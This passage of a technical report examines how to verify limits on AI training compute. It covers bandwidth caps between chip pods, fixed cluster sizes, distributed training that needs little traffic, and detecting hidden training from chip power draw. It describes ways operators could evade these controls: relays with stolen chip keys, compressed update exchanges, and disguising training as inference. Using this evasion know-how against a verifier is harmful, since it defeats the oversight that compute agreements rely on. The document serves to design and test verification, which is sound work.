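| Exchange every 500 steps | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 270 times |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits per number | 336 GB | 3.9 days | 68 times |
| Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold | 13.4 GB | 3.7 hours | 3.7 times |

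These figures assume that the chips sit idle during each exchange. If they kept computing, 100-fold compression would bring the slowdown to a factor of 2.7. Most operators would accept a run that took three or four times as long. To make the run 100 times slower, the verifier would have to lower the cap to about 27 kB/s, less than a third of what the inference pod needs even at one bit per token.

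It is unclear whether anyone could train a model of this size with so little communication. According to Scher and Thiergart's review of work up to 2024, DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges matched ordinary training for a model with 150 million weights. For a model with 1.1 billion weights, results were slightly worse with 125 steps and worse still with 500. A separate method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming results, but only in fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. Scher and Thiergart still think developers could probably combine exchanging data 100 times less often with 100-fold compression.

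Later results partly achieve this. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a start-up, cites INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion weights whose developers reported cutting traffic between copies about 400-fold. It also cites Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version that sends four bits per number and exchanges data while computing continues. A slowdown of 68 to 270 times is therefore a fair estimate for methods that developers have shown to work, though only at smaller scale. A verifier who wants a cap to last for years should plan for a slowdown closer to four times.

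### The limits that researchers propose

Scher and Thiergart use the example of Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on pods of 128 H100s. Each step took 6.2 seconds and produced about 810 GB of gradients, so ordinary training needs 131 GB/s in each direction. Text inference on the same pod needs about 85 kB/s. If the pods exchanged updates that were 100 times smaller, and did so 100 times less often, training would need only 13.1 MB/s. To slow even that run about 100-fold, Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 Mb/s (125 kB/s) in each direction. This number is illustrative and depends heavily on the assumed training method. If the pods exchanged updates every 500 steps instead of every 100, the same cap would slow training only about 21-fold.

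Pods can also split one model between them through pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods training a very deep model whose layers pass on 5,000 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens a second, while Llama's training processed 2.6 million. Even with 100-fold compression, the pipeline would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training, so at this cap pipelines are much less of a threat than DiLoCo.

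Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* derives a similar cap of 100 kB/s, for a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s, from how much text Google's chips process. Lucid Computing proposes a cap of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s), or 125 MB/s, for a pod of 72 newer chips. It estimates text traffic at 5 to 6 MB/s, including overheads, but allows for image-heavy requests, which could need 30 to 60 MB/s.

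Applied to the 671-billion-weight model with ten-second steps, the four caps have very different effects:

| Proposal | Cap in each direction | Slowdown, exchange every 500 steps | Slowdown with 100-fold compression as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 100 kB/s | 2,700 times | 28 times |
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 kB/s | 2,100 times | 22 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 270 times | 3.7 times |
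| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 3.1 times | 1.02 times |

Lucid Computing would combine the cap with small pods and random routing. To train a model ten times the size of today's largest, several pods would have to share each copy, because one pod would be too small to hold it all. A router would send every incoming request to a randomly chosen pod, so a pod with the model's first layers couldn't reliably reach the pod with the next ones. The company estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as long.

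That estimate comes from an appendix written by an AI model, and Lucid Computing has neither built the system nor had anyone attack it. The appendix also warns that the slowdown could fall to a factor of about 25 if the operator chose which pods shared a router. It is doubtful that the cap and the router would stop DiLoCo from training a model efficiently across several pods when the model fits in one, although the brief says they would. At 125 MB/s the exchange takes only three hours without compression, and random routing does little to hinder training when every pod needs the same averaged update.

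The estimates of legitimate text traffic also differ by a factor of about 70, from 85 kB/s to 6 MB/s for pods of roughly similar size. Faster chips explain part of the difference. Operators will need higher caps as inference speeds up, while better compression calls for lower ones.

### The test on four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Aaron Scher, tested the idea on real hardware in July 2026. They rented two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 12.5 GB/s Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds and sent the readings to a database, which raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold.

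They ran two ordinary training jobs, three kinds of inference and one DiLoCo job:

| Workload | Model | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and a Mixtral model (3.7 billion) | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo, exchange every 500 steps | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Almost none, with bursts of 150–200 MB/s |
| Writing text | Llama 2 (70 billion) | About 10 kB/s |
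| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Up to 700 kB/s |
| Generating five-second videos | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB/s, and less than for images |

Video needed less bandwidth than images because each clip took so long to compute. This weakens Scher and Thiergart's concern that a cap would rule out everything but text, although 700 kB/s is well above the 125 kB/s they suggested.

DiLoCo cut the training job's total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts were still easy to distinguish from inference traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose two alerts, one for traffic above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. The hourly alert matters because a short burst can fall between two 15-second readings. They also concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would keep the training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time.

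The hourly limit is the stricter of the two, since 2 GB an hour averages 556 kB/s. An image service that ran at its peak rate for a full hour would send 2.5 GB and set off a false alarm. The test service handled only one request every two seconds, so a busier service would need a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let operators negotiate a higher limit if they can show that their inference needs it, but an operator planning to cheat would also want one.

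The DiLoCo job was also an easy test. One exchange for a model with 8 billion weights is 16 GB at 16 bits per number, which would take eight hours at 2 GB an hour. Compressed 100-fold, it would be 160 MB and could pass below both thresholds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only a basic version of DiLoCo, and they say it is unknown whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

A four-chip setup is also very different from a production cluster, which may spread one model over dozens of chips and mix inference with experiments. The large gap between training and inference fits the theory, so it will probably hold for similar workloads at larger scale, though the exact thresholds may not.

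Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the monitor runs on the operator's servers and the operator therefore controls both the measurement and the report. They think an average developer could hide a violation without much effort, and recommend the software only as a voluntary, confidence-building measure within one country.

### Software, firmware and wiring

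A stronger version would put the cap where the operator can't change it. Network cards can already limit bandwidth. Broadcom (2026) lists hardware traffic shaping and a per-port rate limit among the features of its Thor Ultra card. The card's firmware applies the limit, so an operator may not be able to remove it by changing only the server's ordinary software. But the card is still inside the operator's server, and a verifier normally relies on a digital signature to know that the card's firmware is genuine.

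The limiter can also be a separate device on the cable. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, which can inspect, encrypt or slow down traffic. AMD describes a mode in which administrators control its Salina DPU over the network, and the server supplies only electrical power and needs no software for it. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual trays, the units that slide into a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a success but give no measurements. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is also testing network taps, which copy traffic for later checking, on a rack of Nvidia H200s.

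With a DPU, the verifier has to trust the DPU instead of the server. Anyone who can change its settings can raise the cap, and a flaw in its design could have the same effect. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying, without success, to build electronics that both sides could trust. There is no accepted way to prove that an electronic device has no hidden weakness. Researchers have even altered a chip's behaviour by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the circuit layout untouched.

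A bandwidth cap requires less trust between the verifier and the operator than most monitoring equipment does. Lucid Computing suggests placing two limiters in series, one built by each side. Data can pass no faster than the slower device allows, so the verifier needs to trust only its own. A limiter only has to count bytes, so the operator can encrypt the traffic before it reaches either device, which wouldn't work with a network tap that checks content.

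Wiring can also limit bandwidth. Clymer proposes disconnecting the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB/s by Clymer's estimate, and replacing them with ordinary copper connections at about 100 MB/s. An inspector can see that a cable is missing and that a plug blocks the socket. At 100 MB/s, training that exchanged gradients after every step would be about 1,300 times slower, but DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges would be only 3.7 times slower. Removing the fast cables is therefore a good first measure, but the remaining links also have to be very slow, and most modern Ethernet links run at 1 Gb/s or more. Ethernet's original speed of 10 Mb/s, or 1.25 MB/s, would be about right for Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit. An inspector could test such a link by trying to send data faster than that.

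| Where the cap is | What the verifier checks | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the operator's servers | Reports of traffic | The servers, and everyone who can change their software |
| Firmware in a network card or DPU | The device, its settings and its reports | The manufacturer, the firmware, and everyone who can change the settings |
| Wiring | Cables, blocked ports and the speed of the slow links | The inspectors' search for other links, and the seals or cameras between visits |

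Only the cap in the wiring can work without cryptography, and only if inspectors check it in person. An operator who breaks the agreement can easily undo this cap by plugging the cables back in. Scher and Thiergart see some benefit in this, because states may be more willing to accept a limit they can reverse. Reconnecting thousands of cables would be hard to hide from cameras, and training a large model afterwards would still take weeks.

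### The links that a cap has to cover

An AI server has several network connections, and a limit on one is useless if data can take another. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, one network joins the chips within each rack, a second joins the racks, and Ethernet links handle storage, management and outside connections, according to NVIDIA's *Networking*. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on inference, describes servers in which each chip has its own 400 Gb/s network card and the server has another card, of up to 400 Gb/s, for storage. If two pods could write to and read from the same storage at that speed, they could exchange updates through it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the connections inside each server.

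Capping the storage link would also affect legitimate work. During an AI agent's long task, the operator can save the model's intermediate results and reload them for the next request instead of processing the whole history again. *DualPath* treats storage speed as a bottleneck for this kind of inference. Under a cap, the pod would have to contain the storage or reprocess the history for each request. Lucid Computing's design reprocesses the history because its random router may send the next request to a different pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test inference with saved results, so how much a cap would hinder agents is unknown.

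Hidden links are harder to deal with. Scher and Thiergart note that a phone on a 5G network can reach about 500 Mb/s, 500 times their cap. Other researchers have trained a small model with a billion weights over links of that speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would also have to open the servers to look for undeclared radios. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo's review of the field rates both physical security and checks on the installation of network taps as not on track.

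Even an honest operator sometimes has to exceed the cap, because a pod must load a model's weights before running it, which would take about 75 days for Llama 3.1 at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch between 1 Mb/s and 400 Gb/s. The operator could use the faster setting once every 48 hours, for example, and inspectors or cameras could monitor the switch's position.

But a link that can load a model quickly can also carry training updates. At 400 Gb/s, the 1.342 TB exchange takes 27 seconds, so pods could train separately for two days and exchange everything when the switch opened. Two days is about 17,000 ten-second steps, far more than the 500 steps between exchanges in the DiLoCo tests. Training might therefore work poorly, but the verifier shouldn't rely on that.

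Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading sends data in only one direction. The fast link could be an optical fibre with a transmitter outside the pod and only a receiver inside, so the cap would still apply to updates leaving the pod. They also suggest loading models through a server that the verifier trusts, which would first check that the model is approved. This check could compare a hash of the weights with a list on paper, which would not require public-key cryptography.

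### Training that needs little traffic

The calculations so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and every weight changes. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computing can go into generating attempts, which is inference and can therefore continue under a bandwidth cap.

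Clymer argues that a developer could generate attempts on capped servers, compute the updates at a small undeclared site, and train almost as fast as before. This worry is realistic because a site with a few thousand chips is hard to find. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge the gap and leave it to future work. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a similar problem with models that learn mainly from text written by other models, because producing that text is also inference.

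Clymer concludes that a bandwidth cap would hardly slow training without a further check. For example, the verifier could wipe the servers' memory every few minutes or confirm that approved inference accounts for more than 95% of their computing. No prototype met either standard when Clymer first wrote this. A later note says that a version of the second check, based on what the servers hold in memory, is probably workable at short notice. Amodo lists memory wipes among its current projects. If Clymer is right, a cap can help enforce a ban on large pretraining runs, but it would be weak evidence of compliance with a limit on all training.

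Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to reduce traffic. The developer trains two narrow tables and adds their product to a large table of weights, instead of adjusting the large table directly. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the narrow tables might be 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000. Together they contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% of the large table's 100 million. If the same share applied to the whole 671-billion-weight model, an exchange would shrink from 1.342 TB to 4.3 GB and take 72 minutes at 1 MB/s. With exchanges every 500 steps, the run would take less than twice as long as without a cap. Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt finished models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin list its use in pretraining as an open question.

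A cap also has no effect on training inside a single pod. A pod could fine-tune a finished model, or train a small one from scratch, without sending any updates out. Clymer adds that a developer could run thousands of small experiments this way, one per rack, and send out only the results. This matters more when pods contain more chips, because a larger pod can do more training by itself.

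## Fixed limits on cluster size

A bandwidth cap does not limit training inside a single pod, so the number of chips in the pod matters too. In a fixed set, the manufacturer or verifier decides in advance how many and which chips belong to the pod, and the operator cannot join several pods into a larger cluster.

### An exemption from export controls

Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the idea to a January 2024 working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The paper's subtitle repeats the heading of a question that BIS, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, put to the public in October 2023. BIS was tightening its rules on advanced AI chips and asked for technical designs that would make some chips safe to exempt. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips that exchange data quickly with one another, but with a limit of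 1 GB/s on data entering the product, leaving it, or both. Buyers could still use it to train small and medium-sized models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that states could export network-limited chips to countries they would not allow to buy normal ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that connect only to a predefined list of approved chips, and describes this as a way to help export inspectors, not as perfect security.

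A limit of 1 GB/s is now too high. At that speed, pods would take about 22 minutes to exchange updates for a model with 671 billion weights. Training would be 135 times slower if they exchanged updates after every ten-second step, but only 27% slower if they used DiLoCo and exchanged them every 500 steps. The draft treaty on superintelligence allows links of up to 25 Gb/s, or about 3 GB/s, between groups of chips that count as separate clusters, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). A fixed set would need a far slower link to the outside, such as the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested.

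### Membership by key or by wiring

In one version that BIS describes, each chip proves its membership to the others with a digital signature, and a tamperproof circuit in the chip holds the private key. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe a similar fixed set, in which the manufacturer authorises each chip to connect only with the others in its pod. The chips test for changed firmware or added chips, and stop working if they find either. Membership in both versions therefore depends on keys, which suits export controls because a seller can't station inspectors in every foreign data centre.

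Suppose chip 1 accepts data only from the 127 other chips in its pod, including chip 2. An operator who has calculated chip 2's private key can replace chip 2 with a relay that signs messages as chip 2 and passes on data from another pod. Chip 1 accepts the data because the signatures are valid. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could carry averaged updates between pods, so most of the chips could stay untouched.

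The manufacturer could load the same secret key into all 128 chips during assembly. The chips would then authenticate one another with tags based on that key. This would avoid public-key cryptography if the operator could not read the key and the chips accepted no firmware updates signed with a private key.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a more adaptable system, called encrypted cluster formation, which draws a new boundary for each job:

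1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which.
2. The guarantee processor on each chip gets the public keys of the approved recipients, either from an outside authority or from a stored list.
3. It generates a random session key, encrypts it with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys and use it to read the data that follows.

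A chip that is not on the list receives only unreadable data. AES, a shared-key cipher, encrypts the traffic. Encrypting everything on an H100's fastest links would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power. But the session keys depend on public-key encryption. An operator with the private keys could recover the session keys and let any number of extra chips join the job, or forge the authority's approval for a larger cluster.

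In a hardwired pod, the fast cables lead only to the pod's own switches, and a single slow link connects the pod to the outside. The verifier seals or removes all other ports. The cabling determines which chips belong to the pod, so chips don't have to authenticate themselves with keys that could be stolen. This version can do without cryptography only where inspectors can visit, so it would work better under a treaty than for the unsupervised exports that BIS had in mind.

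### What one pod can train

A pod of 128 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and sustaining 40% of that speed, performs about 5.1 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ a year. Newer chips are faster. Parshall counts a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips as about 18 H100s, so a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation chips like these is equivalent to about 162 H100s.

| Pod | Operations in a year | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
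|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2.0 × 10²³ | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 128 H100s | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 7 months | 6 years | 62 years |
| 72 Blackwell chips | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 6 months | 5 years | 49 years |
| 256 H100s | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 3 years | 31 years |
| 256 Blackwell chips | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 weeks | 17 months | 14 years |

These figures are for 16-bit training, and 8-bit training would roughly halve the times. Two existing laws set thresholds higher than the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations, and neither bans training above its threshold. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers that exceed 10²⁶.

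An operator is unlikely to train one model for many years, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it. Suppose the operator wants a model by a certain date, and its effective computing per day of training grows at a rate *g* each year. A run that starts *T* years before that date does total effective computing proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. For a world under a strict treaty, Parshall uses Rahman's assumptions that chips improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50% and budgets by 3%. Adding the natural logarithms of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03 gives *g* = 0.49, so the longest sensible run is about two years.

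In two years, the 72-chip Blackwell rack could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations with 8-bit numbers, just short of the EU threshold. The pod of 256 Blackwell chips would easily exceed it. Neither would come near California's threshold, so a fixed set of this size could keep each pod well below the training compute of today's largest models. It could not enforce the draft treaty's cap, which all the pods in the table except the smallest could break within a year. A limit on the number of chips also becomes looser with each new chip generation, which is a reason to set the limit in H100-equivalents, as the treaty does.

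### The smallest useful pod

Small pods are a simple solution only for models they can serve. At one byte per weight, a model with 671 billion weights needs 671 GB, which fits on nine H100s with 80 GB each. A model ten times larger would need 84 H100s for the weights alone. Those 84 chips could perform slightly more than 10²⁴ operations in a year, so the smallest pod able to hold this model could break the draft treaty's cap. Real services need additional memory for users' conversations, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say one copy of a model may run on dozens or even low hundreds of chips.

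Training takes more memory per weight, because the chips also have to store gradients and other running values. In Rahman's simulation, 16 H100s with a total of 1,280 GB of memory train a model with 91 billion weights, or about 14 bytes per weight. At that ratio, the 84-chip pod has enough memory to train a model with 480 billion weights, larger than Llama 3.1. But the pod would need about 36 years to match the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1, so speed would limit the operator long before memory did.

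This suggests building inference pods from chips with large memory and modest speed. For example, fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory. But Rahman found that such chips are also often the best choice for an operator who trains across many small sites, because each site can hold a larger model. The draft treaty therefore also caps the memory of an unregistered cluster at 1,280 GB, which makes small clusters less useful for serving large models.

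New inference hardware may require pods with more chips. NVIDIA sells a rack of 256 Groq 3 LPX chips that works alongside its 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. The two racks handle different parts of the calculation for each token, so they need a fast link between them. A pod would therefore have to include all 328 chips, more than the 256 in the BIS example. But the Groq rack has only 128 GB of fast on-chip memory, so counting it as 256 ordinary AI chips would greatly overstate its value for training a large model.

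### Changing a finished model

A pod that is too small to train a leading model from scratch can still improve one. The draft treaty would cap fine-tuning at 10²³ operations. The pod of 128 H100s could reach that cap in 23 days, and an unregistered cluster of 16 could reach it in six months. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 10²³ operations are enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on 240 billion tokens.

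Those tokens can come from a better model through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a large one. If 72 chips each generated 10,000 tokens a second, a high rate for a large model, they would produce 240 billion tokens in four days. At two bytes per token, sending the text to another pod through a 1 MB/s link would take less than six days. A bandwidth cap and a fixed set therefore do little to prevent distillation, even together.

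Reinforcement learning also divides well between pods, because generating attempts can be most of the work. The slow part is sending the new weights back to the pods generating attempts. For the 671-billion-weight model, this takes more than two weeks at 1 MB/s but minutes at the BIS limit, and LoRA would shorten it further. Rahman considers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning easier to distribute than pretraining. A fixed set therefore mainly limits pretraining, and gives much weaker protection once an operator has a capable model to start from.

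### Rahman's simulation of many small sites

Rahman simulates an operator that combines small clusters to evade a size limit. The clusters, each no faster than 16 H100s, exchange data at 100 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the training run may last up to two years.

The simulator multiplies the computation by an efficiency factor for each source of loss. Exchanging updates infrequently reduces effective computation by 2–10%, and compressing them 150-fold reduces it by about 1%. Averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data causes the largest loss in most runs, leaving 15–90% of the computation effective. Splitting a model across sites causes further loss. The last factor accounts for limited memory, which forces the operator to train a small model on more data than is efficient.

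For example, 34 sites with 16 Nvidia GH200 chips per site have 544 chips in total. At 40% of their 8-bit speed, the chips perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations in two years. Distributing the training across sites reduces this to 37%, or 10²⁵ operations. Because the model is too small for this much training, it is only as good as one trained efficiently with 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Operations, after losses from distribution | Sites | Chips at each site | Operations for an equally good model, trained efficiently | Cost of hardware |
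|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 16 H100s | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 16 GH200s | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1) | 625 | 50 A100s | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The sites with GH200s and A100s have more than 1,280 GB of memory, so the treaty's memory cap would require the operator to register them. The two-site run would still be possible.

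The operator of several fixed sets could have a much easier task than the operator of Rahman's sites. A pod built to the BIS example would have 16 times as many chips as one of those sites and a link 80 times as fast. Using 8-bit numbers, its 256 H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in two years. Eight such pods could reach 10²⁶ operations in that time if distributing the work caused no loss of efficiency. At 37% efficiency, it would take 22 pods, or about 5,600 chips, compared with 75,000 in the simulation. A fixed set with a fast outside link would therefore do little to constrain a buyer of several pods.

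The simulation extrapolates far beyond the experiments it is based on, but a later result supports one of its assumptions. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Parshall changed how the simulator handles the loss from averaging copies and found that dividing a run among sites adds little computation unless there are many of them, with little memory and slow links. Rahman's figures for the largest runs may therefore be too high.

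### Detecting a new connection

An operator using DiLoCo needs only one fast cable per pod, so an inspector can't count on seeing a lot of new wiring. With 100 hardwired pods, the inspector should check every pod's outside link and sealed ports. Cameras could monitor the links and ports between visits, although a technician adding a cable might look much like one making a repair.

Finding a relay in a pod that depends on keys is harder, because the relay could replace any chip. If there were 100 relays among 12,800 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 91% chance of including at least one. With two relays, which would be enough to join two pods, the chance would be only 5%. Inspectors would also have to check the server's ordinary processor and its network connections, since O'Gara and colleagues point out that data can travel through these instead of the direct links between AI chips.

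### The cost to honest operators

Fixing the set of chips in a pod makes broken chips harder to replace. One American computing centre replaced 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, a pod of 72 would lose one about every three years, and two spares would be enough for four years in about 86% of pods if failures were independent. Heavier use could cause more failures. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to add a replacement securely to a pod that authenticates its chips. In a hardwired pod, an inspector could watch a technician replace a failed chip, but would have to be available each time.

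Operators would also be unable to combine pods for large jobs that the rules allow, such as some scientific simulations. A pod sized for today's models might be too small for the next generation, and the owner could not connect two of them. O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, an adjustable cap that lets a regulator remotely change how many chips may connect. The owner would not have to rebuild the pod, but the cap would be only as secure as the regulator's private key.

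## Telling training from inference by a single chip's power draw

A pod with a slow link to the outside can still train a model on its own chips, and an inspector can't tell from the wiring alone whether it does. The current each chip draws offers a clue because training and inference load a chip differently, and the difference appears in the current even when the operator's records omit it.

### The rhythm of a training step

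In each training step, the chip runs the model on some examples (the forward pass), calculates the gradient (the backward pass) and changes the weights (the optimiser update). Inference consists only of forward passes.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the backward pass takes longer than the forward pass because a typical layer needs two large matrix multiplications instead of one. *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (Braga, Kemme and colleagues, 2026) timed each part of a training step on a server with four Nvidia A100 chips. For language models, the forward pass took 29–34% of the time and the backward pass 58–65%. The update and the exchange of data between chips together took 3–11%.

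The weight update is short but easy to recognise because the chip draws less power during it. If each training step uses eight texts of 512 tokens, the forward and backward passes perform roughly 25,000 operations per weight, at about six per token. The update performs perhaps a dozen operations per weight. But for each weight, the chip has to read the old value, the gradient and some running averages from memory, then write the new values back, so its arithmetic circuits are idle for most of the update.

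Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and spends much more of its time waiting for data from memory. *AIMeter* (2025) reports that power peaked nearly 90 watts higher in prefill than in decode for a model with 7 billion weights.

A single high or low reading proves little. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) examined 286 ways of running a model without training it. In 101 of them, the balance between calculation and memory traffic was within the range for training. A verifier therefore has to look at how the signal changes over time.

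### What a clamp-on probe measures

A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wire that closes around a power cable. A change in the cable's current changes the magnetic field around it, which induces a voltage in the loop. The coil can measure the current without touching the metal or interrupting the supply. Since the supply voltage is nearly constant, current and power rise and fall together.

The coil can't detect a steady current. The coil model that researchers have used on AI chips responds to fluctuations between 34 hertz (cycles per second) and 30 megahertz. A training step often takes around a second, which is too slow for the coil to follow directly. But the faster fluctuations grow stronger and weaker as the chip moves through the parts of each step, and this pattern reveals the rhythm of the steps.

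### The test on one H200

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 recordings of five seconds each, at about 10 million samples a second. For each of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, they made ten recordings of inference and thirty of training. The training recordings covered ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, and a variant that updates the weights only after several batches. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying data and sitting idle.

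Their classifier reduces each recording to 30 numbers. Most describe how the signal's energy is spread across frequencies, and the rest describe its timing, such as how regularly it repeats. None depends on the signal's overall strength, so the classifier can't learn that certain models draw more current. It then uses two random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The first determines whether the chip is doing AI work, and if it is, the second distinguishes training from inference.

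When tested on models it had not learned from, the classifier labelled 97% of the recordings correctly. Guessing "training" every time would have been right for 55%. The classifier's F1 score, averaged with equal weight across the three classes, was 0.955 out of 1. A high F1 score requires finding most of the recordings in a class and seldom putting others there by mistake.

An error rate of 3% is good for a first test but too high for a system that raises an alarm whenever it classifies a single recording as training. A day contains 17,280 five-second windows. If the classifier mistook 3% of an honest operator's inference windows for training, each chip would cause about 500 false alarms a day. The inference recordings also contained only prefill, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier handles decode.

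### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four classes of disguise. They tested two versions of the classifier. The original was trained without any disguised recordings, and the hardened version was trained with recordings from every class of disguise except the one being tested.

| Class of disguise | Detected before hardening | Detected after hardening | Loss of training speed |
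|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the slowdowns come from four of them. LoRA is the hardest to detect because it changes few weights, which makes the update very brief. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the dip in current during an update, which raised detection of LoRA to 98–100%. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the result doesn't predict how well it would catch a new one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set its threshold.

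A loss of 28–69% would stretch a 100-day training run to between 139 and 326 days. That would deter a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not a state that badly wanted the model. The loss would also matter less to an operator with real customers for the inference.

### The chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect training without a probe. Nvidia's chips already report figures such as power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, and the researchers read nine of these counters once a second. They tested nine types of chip and 20 families of disguise over about 117 chip-hours.

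The classifier's accuracy averaged 98.2% over the whole collection. On families of disguise it had not been trained on, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It did worst on LoRA training by such an attacker, detecting only 42.6% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their faster probe makes this kind of disguise much harder. The comparison isn't fair, though, because their disguises were not designed with knowledge of the classifier.

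Two of Rahman and Tajdari's results are also encouraging for probes. A classifier trained on data from eight types of chip was at least 99% accurate on the ninth when the workloads were undisguised. Disguises spread over several chips in a server were easier to detect than those on one chip, partly because the chips had to exchange data, and at least 99.6% of these multi-chip disguises were caught.

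All of this depends on the counter readings being genuine. The operator's software collects and reports them, so it could invent readings or replay old ones from real inference. A better classifier can't fix this, so Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that protects the counters and signs each reading, which makes the evidence depend on a private key again.

The verifier's probe measures the magnetic field around a cable, which software can't forge. To change the reading, the operator has to either change what the chip does, which slows down training, or tamper with the equipment, which seals and cameras can reveal. This evidence requires no cryptography if inspectors collect the recordings in person and analyse them on their own computer.

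An outside meter can also detect what the counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a plug-in power meter and ran 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the meter's reading rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the chip reported. The rest of the computer usually drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts during several of the disguises, because they kept its main processor busy.

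### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier that works in one laboratory may fail in another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) rebuilt both versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings made with the same types of chip and probe. The original version completely missed one of three runs in which training shared the chip with inference. The hardened version caught all three, but also labelled every window of honest prefill as training. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson sampled at about a fiftieth of the original rate. The rebuilt classifier also reached only 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings.

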